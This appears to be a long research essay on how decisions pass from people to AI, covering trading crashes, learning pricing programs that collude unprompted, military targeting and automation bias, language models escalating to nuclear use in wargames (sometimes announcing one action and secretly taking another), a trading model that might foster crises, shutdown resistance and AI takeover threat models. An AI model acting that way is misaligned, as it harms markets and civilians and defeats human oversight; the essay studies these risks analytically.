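In the fourth mechanism, persuasion increases delegation by accident. Suppose a government's opponents flood the internet with fake recordings of troop movements. Officials can no longer check each one themselves, so they ask an AI which recordings are real, and after a few months they stop questioning its answers. Evidence for this mechanism would have to show that people who see more fakes consult AI more often and accept its verdicts without being able to tell whether it is reliable.

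Recent experiments support the second part. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked undergraduates questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the third of four experiments, the last question discussed was always one the participant had answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued against that answer.

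The assistant's record mattered a great deal when participants had been able to see the right answer after each discussion. A previously reliable assistant talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they were almost certain of, compared with 21% for an assistant that had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant changed 38% of participants' minds and the unreliable one 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

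People's trust in an assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, although the researchers had expected it to build up as the assistant proved itself. In a polluted information environment, that evidence may never appear. If a fabricated video of a secret meeting is never exposed, for example, nobody learns whether the AI judged it correctly.

The first part, that fakes drive people to AI, is still a conjecture. People who no longer trust what they see online might turn to a newspaper they know, or stop believing anything. Deepfakes could also make them suspicious of AI in general, which would slow delegation. The undergraduates lost trust when they found out that the assistant had misled them. Voters who learn that a recording of their president was an AI fake might become warier too, or they might blame whoever made it and think no worse of the software that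 manages their pension. No experiment has yet shown which reaction is more common.

### Competition, cost and speed

Companies and armies may delegate decisions to AI simply because those that refuse will lose to rivals that delegate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, calls this the erosion of control. In its account, AI systems first write emails and handle administration, then run projects, then departments, and then supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. Each handover saves time or money, so a company that holds back falls behind.

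Dependence on AI then reinforces itself. Once AI-run businesses set the pace, people cannot follow events closely enough to supervise those businesses, which then need still more AI. Staff lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Armies face similar pressure, because a force without automated systems would be no match for one that has them. In this account, a series of sensible decisions is enough to hand authority to AI, without anyone intending it or being deceived.

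AI Impacts presents a more general argument that if AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, most decisions will go to AI wherever competence matters. A system can count as better because it is cheaper or faster, even if its decisions are no wiser. The main counterargument it lists is that people already own software far better than them at particular tasks and have not lost power as a result. For instance, a driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still chooses the destination. This is a good reason to doubt that delegation always ends in a loss of control, but not to doubt that people hand decisions to whatever makes them well.

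Both accounts are arguments rather than measurements, and both assume that buyers can tell which system decides best. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher also quoted by AI Impacts, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews and references would not reliably separate the honest applicants from those who only seem honest, so the job could easily go to whoever is most convincing.

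Persuasion can therefore be part of competition, particularly when results are slow or hard to check. A trading firm sees its profits and losses every day, so bad software should soon lose its good reputation. A ministry that buys missile-defence software may never see it face a real attack, so it has to judge the software by tests, demonstrations and the sellers' arguments.

### Would delegation happen without persuasion?

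Automated trading shows that people can hand decisions to software without being persuaded by AI. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market too quickly for people to intervene. Firms had given software that much authority twelve years before ChatGPT appeared.

Public distrust has not stopped people from using AI at work. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and about 30% of their messages relate to paid work, according to figures that Jones and colleagues cite. Yet American voters rejected nearly every data centre they were asked about. The comparison is rough, because asking a chatbot for help differs from letting an agent act alone, and people may oppose a data centre without distrusting AI's judgement. Still, a company can automate its accounts department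 without public approval, so delegation can continue while the public turns against AI.

Delegation has made much less progress where it needs the public's consent. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 60% of people said they would accept giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions, with politicians keeping the rest. But AI "candidates" in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan attracted publicity but few votes, and support for an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, fell in later elections. People's stated views on delegation are evidently a poor guide to what they will do. This is a problem for research on delegation, because most studies measure intentions or self-reported use, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes, and few observe people relying on AI for decisions that matter.

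The difference between companies and voters suggests where persuasion could matter. Suppose that an organisation delegates a decision when:

expected gain > resistance

An institution's expected gain is what its leaders think they would save or win by delegating decisions to AI. Resistance is everything that holds them back, such as legal limits, public anger and their own doubts. On an invented scale, a bank might expect a gain of 10 from automated trading and face a resistance of 2, so it will automate whether or not anyone campaigns for it. A defence ministry might expect a gain of 4 from automated missile defence and face a resistance of 6, so it holds back. If propaganda about an imminent attack cuts the resistance to 3, the ministry goes ahead. But if it expected no gain, removing all the resistance would make no difference.

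In the ministry's case, military rivalry had already made delegating decisions to AI attractive, and persuasion removes an obstacle to it. Persuasion could also make leaders want to delegate by convincing them that the software is better than it is. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this false confidence can last when people don't find out whether the AI was right, but tends to fade when they do.

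The evidence better fits the more modest claim that persuasion can remove resistance to delegating decisions to AI where competition already creates pressure to do so. Even this claim lacks a clear real-world example, and the 2026 midterms showed that resistance can survive heavy spending. In the story of the strait, the propaganda could help explain why voters accepted automated weapons, but the investment firms would probably have automated their trading without it.

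## What happens when automated systems trade without human approval?

Investment firms have let software trade without prior human approval for decades, so there is a long record of what can happen when they do. Two of the best-known failures came from programs that followed simple fixed rules very quickly, and people contained both within an hour. Programs that learn their own strategies raise a different problem, because they can do harm without causing the sudden price movements that trigger a trading halt.

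### What firms delegate

The most limited kind of delegation is order execution. If a pension fund offered a million shares at once, it would push the price down, so it uses a program to split the sale into thousands of small orders. The fund's managers decide what to sell, and the program sets the timing and size of each order.

Market making gives software more discretion. A market maker continually offers to buy a share at, say, $10.00 and to sell it at $10.01, and earns the difference. This lets other investors trade whenever they like. Nobody could update these offers by hand as quickly as prices change, so programs set them and decide when to withdraw them.

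Some funds also let software choose what to own. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) cites figures from the period showing that hedge funds that rely on algorithms accounted for about 27% of investors' share trading in 2017. Agents built on language models are newer. One might read a company's results, search for news about its rivals, form an opinion and place an order through a broker.

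How a program gets its strategy matters as much as the job it does. A rule-based program follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "sell if the price falls 2%". A learning program works out its own strategy by trial and error, keeping whatever earned money. Denicolò, Calvano and colleagues (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* that rule-based software can collude with a competitor's software only as far as someone designed or instructed it to, while software that learns can collude without being designed or told to.

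### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash comes from the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their reports. The main one is dated 30 September 2010.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the company's last sale of that size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price,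 had taken more than five hours.

The 9% rule rested on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. If 40,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell about 3,600 in the next. If volume then doubled, it would sell 7,200. But volume can double without any new investors if traders pass the same contracts around more often.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they began selling, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200 contracts. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

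Meanwhile, by 2:45 p.m., the outstanding offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. CME Group runs the exchange where E-Minis trade. Its executive chairman told the US Senate that, in the last moments, sales of just 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second (Duffy, 2010). The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points.

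That fall triggered an automatic safeguard, which stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price was slightly higher, and CME Group reports that it rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. No one had switched off the mutual fund company's program, which kept selling during the recovery. The pause worked because it gave buyers time to return.

Individual shares fared worse. Many market-making programs were designed to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then matched with placeholder offers, which market makers post at absurd prices and don't expect anyone to accept. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of the falling shares, but CME Group found that orders went to other exchanges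 and prices kept dropping. More than two minutes after the E-Mini had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent.

The exchanges afterwards cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds. These trades had been made at prices more than 60% away from the prices just before.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not start it but made the fall worse. CME Group found no sign of improper trading in its early review. Yet in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders and their programs that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to related charges in 2016, though how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed. If they did contribute, the crash was partly caused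 by a person deceiving machines, which the four-step scenario does not include.

Regulators responded by adding more safeguards. In an interview with Marketplace (2011), Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, described a planned rule called "limit up, limit down", which would block orders priced too far from a share's current price. CME Group (2010) argued for uniform price limits across all markets in shares and their derivatives, so that an order stopped in one market could not go through in another. Futures exchanges have kept similar safeguards. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, for example, can halt trading in a contract if its price moves too far within a set time.

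### Knight Capital

In the flash crash, the programs mostly followed their owners' instructions. But two years later, an American broker lost more than $460 million when its program made trades nobody had wanted.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, a technician who was meant to update this program on eight servers missed one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that this server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the old code still worked.

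The update also reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying this signal reached the eighth server, which began buying and selling with no way to tell when it had finished. The server received only 212 customer orders, but in 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 for each order, and lost the equivalent of $10 million a minute.

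The staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Knight's computers sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a huge position building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but that limit was not connected to the program sending the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

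The staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers went back to the old code and also began sending orders without stopping.

Knight could have disconnected the program from the market at any time, but had no procedure for when staff should do so. In October 2011, a different Knight program had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that program without checking whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a firm's financial limits. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about these controls less than five months before the failure.

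Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss and needed a rescue by outside investors within days.

A simple limit on total orders would probably have stopped the program within seconds, and writing one would have required no advance in AI. The failure is still relevant to more capable systems because the program lost money faster than the staff could work out what was wrong, even though they had full authority over it and it did nothing to resist them.

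### How programs can learn to keep prices high

A learning program can cause harm while working as intended. Suppose two shops sell the same goods. If both charge a high price, both do well, but each could do better for a while by undercutting the other. Fear of retaliation can stop them from doing so. Managers who secretly agree to keep prices high break the law. Economists wanted to know whether pricing programs could arrive at the same arrangement by themselves.

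Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs into a simulated market. Each chose from 15 prices and stored only the two prices charged in the previous round. This gave 225 possible situations, so each program kept 3,375 estimates, one for how profitable each price would be in each situation. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate with each other.

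The method is called Q-learning. After every round, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the weight given to future profit relative to present profit. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 10, and the latest round gives a value of 14. The new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 14 = 10.6. At first the program picks prices at random, to try them all. Later it nearly always picks the price with the highest estimate.

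The economists measured profits on a scale where 0% is what firms would earn by competing and 100% is what they would earn by acting as a single monopolist. The programs reached 70% to 90% across a wide range of settings. In the main experiment, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, this retaliation made the original price cut unprofitable. When the programs had no memory of past prices, which makes retaliation impossible, they priced almost competitively.

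The weakest point is how long the programs took. At one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down. That is more than 2,000 years if prices change once a day, or about ten days if they change every second. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier but leave open how fast this would happen in a real market.

Prices change far more often in financial markets, but these markets are also noisier. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), Q-learning programs play investors who know what an asset will be worth at the end of each round. If they buy a lot of an undervalued asset, the market maker notices the demand and raises the price, which reduces their profit. The group would earn the most if every program bought cautiously, but each could gain by buying more than the others. Random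 trades by other investors make it hard to tell what anyone is doing.

The programs became cautious anyway, and Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. When there was little random trading and prices revealed much about who was buying, the programs learned a form of retaliation. They traded cautiously after rounds with moderate price moves and aggressively after rounds with sharp ones, so a program that bought too much would set off a period of competition that cost it money.

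When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not retaliate, but a bias in how they learned had much the same effect. Suppose a program places a large order to buy just as other investors happen to be buying. The price jumps and the program loses heavily. It lowers its estimate of how well large orders do and stops placing them, so it never finds out that it was just unlucky. If the other investors are selling instead, the program makes a big profit and overrates large orders, but it keeps placing them and soon corrects the mistake. Over time, the only errors that remain are those that discourage large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

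In both cases the programs earned more than they would have by competing, at other investors' expense. Trading cost more, and prices reflected the value of assets less accurately.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair complaint about the word, particularly for the second mechanism, which involves no retaliation and which Calvano and colleagues might not count as collusion either. The lack of an agreement makes little difference to the investors who pay more, but it matters a great deal in law, because competition authorities usually look for evidence that firms communicated, and here there is none.

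It is less clear whether this happens in real markets. The main simulations had only two informed investors, and adding more weakened the effect. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. Firms can run that many by training programs in simulated markets, as many hedge funds do. But a program trained against its owner's simulation of a rival may not cooperate with the real one.

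### Similar models reacting alike

Financial regulators worry most about many firms relying on the same few models. If 100 funds use different software and prices fall by 3%, some programs sell and others buy. If 80 of the funds instead use the same language model and feed it the same news, most of them might sell at once, and the resulting price drop would give the model more bad news to react to.

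In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making it worse. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and then act to make one more likely, without its managers intending this or knowing about it. That would be runaway optimisation, though the committee presented it as a possibility, not something it had seen.

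The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed the same kind of herding among its main concerns in a 2024 report, along with dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that funds describing themselves as driven by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for a typical actively managed share fund. Faster trading gives these funds more chances to sell together, but it does not show that they do.

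Herding is much older than AI. Human fund managers read the same newspapers and often panic together. Two funds using the same model may give it different instructions, time horizons and risk limits, so it could well advise one to sell and the other to buy. Regulators could test how similar the decisions would be in a crisis by giving the leading models the same simulated shock.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much trading AI agents do. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they used AI. About 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.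 The survey covered many kinds of use, including fraud detection and customer service, and AI agents have improved greatly since, so it is a poor guide to trading in late 2026. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI.

### What would make the brakes fail

The two crashes support part of the link from delegation to runaway optimisation. In 2010, a program kept following a rule about volume after that rule no longer served its owner's interests, and in 2012 another kept filling orders that were already complete. In each case, the software did most of its damage before anyone understood what was happening. Both programs were rule-based, so the crashes provide evidence about speed and poor safeguards, but little about whether a learning system would develop its own aims.

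Knight had to stop its own program, but in 2010 the futures exchange stopped the fall in the E-Mini by halting trading. An exchange can do this by refusing orders, without having to understand or control any program or find its owner. A halt would work equally well against an AI agent resisting shutdown, provided the agent had to trade through the exchange.

Trading might escape halts by moving elsewhere. In 2010, orders for falling shares went from New York to other exchanges. US markets have since coordinated their halts, but some cryptocurrency exchanges run on software spread over many computers, with no operator able to stop all trading. If AI agents did much of their trading there, regulators would have to find and restrain the people or companies running them, which would take far longer than a five-second trading halt.

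A halt also fails if buyers don't come back. The pause in 2010 worked because many investors thought the new prices were too low. In March 2020, amid bad news about the COVID-19 pandemic, US exchanges halted all share trading on four days, and on one of them the S&P 500 still ended 12% down. If most buyers used similar models that all recommended selling, a pause would only delay the fall.

Expecting a trading halt can make people sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule closed the market early twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Trading programs that learn from experience might also learn to sell before a halt, and they could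 do it much faster than people.

Slow harm is even harder to detect, because trading halts respond to sudden movements. If programs learned to keep trading costs slightly too high for years, no price would move far enough to trigger a halt. Regulators would need to compare prices with those that competition should produce, which is difficult even when investigating human traders. Halting could also become too expensive if firms no longer had staff able to do the programs' work.

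Cancelling trades is a useful last resort, because a trade is mostly a change in records. After the flash crash, someone who sold Accenture shares for a cent could get them back. But exchanges can do this only when prices are plainly wrong, as Knight found out, and only when the harm is a transaction they have the power to undo.

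## How much of the decision to use force has been handed to machines?

Armies have given software much of the work that leads up to a strike, mainly finding and recommending targets, even though a missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. Judging by what is public, people still make most decisions to fire, except in narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. But an officer who formally approves every strike may have little real control if recommended targets arrive quickly and the officer has no independent way to check them.

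### Four levels of delegation

Military systems differ in what the software does, and in what happens if the person responsible does nothing.

| Level | What the software does | If the officer does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Suggests targets, which people then decide whether and how to attack | No attack | A program that marks possible rocket launchers on satellite images |
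| Authorisation | Selects a target and prepares to fire, but waits for approval | No attack | A drone that asks its pilot to confirm a target |
| Veto | Fires unless someone stops it | The attack goes ahead | A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles while the crew watches |
| Full autonomy | Selects and attacks targets without supervision | The attack goes ahead | A drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it |

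Only veto and full autonomy count as delegated autonomy, because only they let software act without prior approval. Authorisation and veto can look alike, since in both cases an officer watches a screen and can prevent the attack. But if the officer is confused, distracted or cut off by radio jamming, only the system with a veto fires.

The ship's gun and the radar-hunting drone are both decades old and don't need modern AI. They respond to signals that few civilians produce, such as an object flying towards a ship at missile speed. Recognising an enemy fighter in a crowded street is much harder.

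Some weapons, such as the American Patriot air defence system, can either fire automatically or wait for the crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. An army can therefore delegate more of the decision to fire than it intended through the way it uses weapons it already has.

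### Systems in current use

The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to analyse images and other data and identify possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Maven belongs at the recommendation level because commanders still made the decisions, though it is less clear how carefully they could consider each one.

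Israel has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza, but people disagree about how much humans checked the recommendations. Early news reports said that officers had only seconds to judge a target Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement.

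Even if they are right, the commanders may have made the most important decision before seeing any particular target, because choosing an acceptable error rate settles many cases at once. In a hypothetical example, if they accept recommendations that are right 90% of the time and the software suggests 1,000 people, about 100 will be the wrong people unless someone catches the errors later.

Ukraine uses programs such as Delta to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Its drones have attracted more attention, partly because people often describe them as autonomous. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, says that the "AI-enabled" drones now in the field are mostly flown by pilots, and that people still have to switch them on or launch them. In some, the pilot chooses a target and software steers the last stretch, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts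 the radio link. The pilot still authorises the strike, but does so early and may be unable to call it off.

At least one Ukrainian manufacturer has said that its drones have also found and attacked vehicles by themselves. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because the wreckage looks the same whether the drone or its pilot chose the target. Jamming gives both sides a reason to let drones attack without approval, since a drone that must wait for approval can't attack when the signal is blocked.

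### Automation bias

Requiring human approval helps only if people are willing to reject bad recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions more than their accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is relying on them too little.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After practising five times, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

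Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn's model, fitted to the results, predicts that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would switch 20% of the time after AI advice, people in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. The middle group may switch most often because a little familiarity makes people confident in AI before they have learned how it fails. Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

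Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and separately counted switches to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets made such switches 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

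Training may explain the difference. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was an AI or a human, which is a sensible way to decide whom to trust. But the difference could also have other causes, because the cadets had volunteered for the study, were better at the task in practice, and took part three years after the public did. No lives depended on their answers, and no commander was waiting for them.

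In about 45% of trials in the study, participants kept their own answer when the AI's was correct. This seems to show that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias, but the figure probably overstates how much participants distrusted the AI, because it appears to include people whose own answer was already correct.

Keeping a person in charge can cause errors as well as prevent them, because people may distrust a machine that is right. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

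### When there is too little time to check

Suppose a program recommends 100 targets an hour to one officer, and checking a target properly takes ten minutes. The officer can check six an hour. The other 94 must wait, or the officer must approve them more or less on trust. Checking all 100 would take about 17 officers, so the army would lose part of the saving in staff that made the program attractive. If one officer approves all 100, there is still a person in the loop, with 36 seconds for each decision.

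More time would not help an officer who can see only what the program shows. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, the researchers completely hid one of the identifying features, so participants sometimes could not tell whether the advice was right. An officer whose only evidence is a marked rectangle on a screen is in much the same position. To reject a bad recommendation for a good reason, the officer needs separate evidence, such as a report from a soldier nearby.

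More reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 good recommendations has little reason to expect a bad one, and so becomes less likely to catch it. The total number of mistakes may still fall, because the system makes fewer.

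Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training against automation bias. The West Point results suggest that such training could help. But it can't give officers more time to check the software's recommendations, and it will make little difference if an army orders its staff to follow them.

### Flash wars

The "flash war" argument applies the lesson of the 2010 flash crash to armed conflict. If two rivals let software respond to attacks, their systems could escalate a minor incident before leaders on either side could understand it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes Paul Scharre's warning about algorithms outpacing human deliberation and James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times could make nuclear deterrence less stable.

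Suppose one state's software mistakes a naval exercise for an attack and jams the other state's radar. The other state's software treats the jamming as preparation for a strike and fires at the jammer. The first state's software then fires at the launcher. Each response follows a rule that seemed reasonable to the people who approved it, but neither government decided to start a war. The leaders will be too late if:

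number of steps to serious war × time per step < time leaders need to intervene

An exchange of six five-second steps takes 30 seconds, while a president woken at night might need ten minutes just to learn what is happening. In 2010, the futures exchange could pause trading for everyone, but two hostile armies have no third party that can make them both stop.

Physical distance slows many of these steps. A missile travelling one kilometre a second takes five minutes to cover 300 kilometres, which gives people some time unless the other side's software retaliates as soon as it detects the launch. Cyberattacks and jamming are much faster. The argument is therefore strongest for electronic warfare and for forces already close together, and weaker for wars between distant countries.

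An automated spiral of retaliation also requires both sides to have automated their retaliation. When Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the mistakes did not escalate because no automated system fired back. Defences that can only shoot down incoming missiles cannot start a spiral by themselves. The danger grows when governments also let software attack launchers, radars or command posts.

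A government might deliberately give machines more control over the use of force to make its threats more believable. A rival may doubt that a president would order a devastating counterattack, but has less reason to doubt that a machine programmed to launch one would do so. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible in this way. But reducing human control also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

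### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have no real flash war to study, so several have asked language models to run imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment in which eight copies of the same model each led a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored how aggressive the choices were.

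All five models escalated at first, and none became significantly more peaceful over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." The models with safety training rarely chose nuclear attacks, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

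Those models are long out of date, and their results depended on how people used them. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a similar game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if a short instruction can make a model escalate much less, a careless or hostile instruction might make it escalate much more.

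Payne's experiment used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both models announced a planned action and then secretly chose a real one, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of them the game's simulated accidents had made GPT-5.2's action more extreme than the one it chose. No model chose to surrender or make even a small concession.

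In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained. It lost all of these games and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. A test without time pressure would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was with a deadline.

However, the rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. The crisis was a game and the models could treat it as one, whereas a real president who used nuclear weapons would have to consider the dead, the country's allies and the risk of retaliation against its cities.

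Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which asked eight models for single recommendations instead. Each escalation question described a crisis and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 had used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study, including those against itself.

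Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in 31 decisions would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. That is only half of Payne's figure, so the rules, the models or the pressure of a long crisis must have mattered too.

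The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Overall, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that might reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

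These experiments are therefore a poor guide to what an army using AI would do in a real crisis. As Payne acknowledges, nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions. A model is more likely to be one adviser among many, but its instability is a problem even in that role. Two officers could ask the same system the same question and bring their general opposite recommendations, each believing its answer was conclusive.

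### Would armies hand over enough to lose control?

Some AI safety researchers fear that militaries will depend so heavily on AI that a misaligned system could use their weapons to seize power. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, thinks this is unlikely. An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten armies into standing down. Steckler doubts that an AI could take over existing weapons, mainly because people operate most military equipment, keep it physically secure and don't connect it to the internet.

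Steckler's company had about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. Steckler says that even AI agents that controlled the entire internet and power grid could have disabled almost none of it. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its weapons would become vulnerable to an AI takeover only if it replaced much of its equipment with technology that doesn't exist yet.

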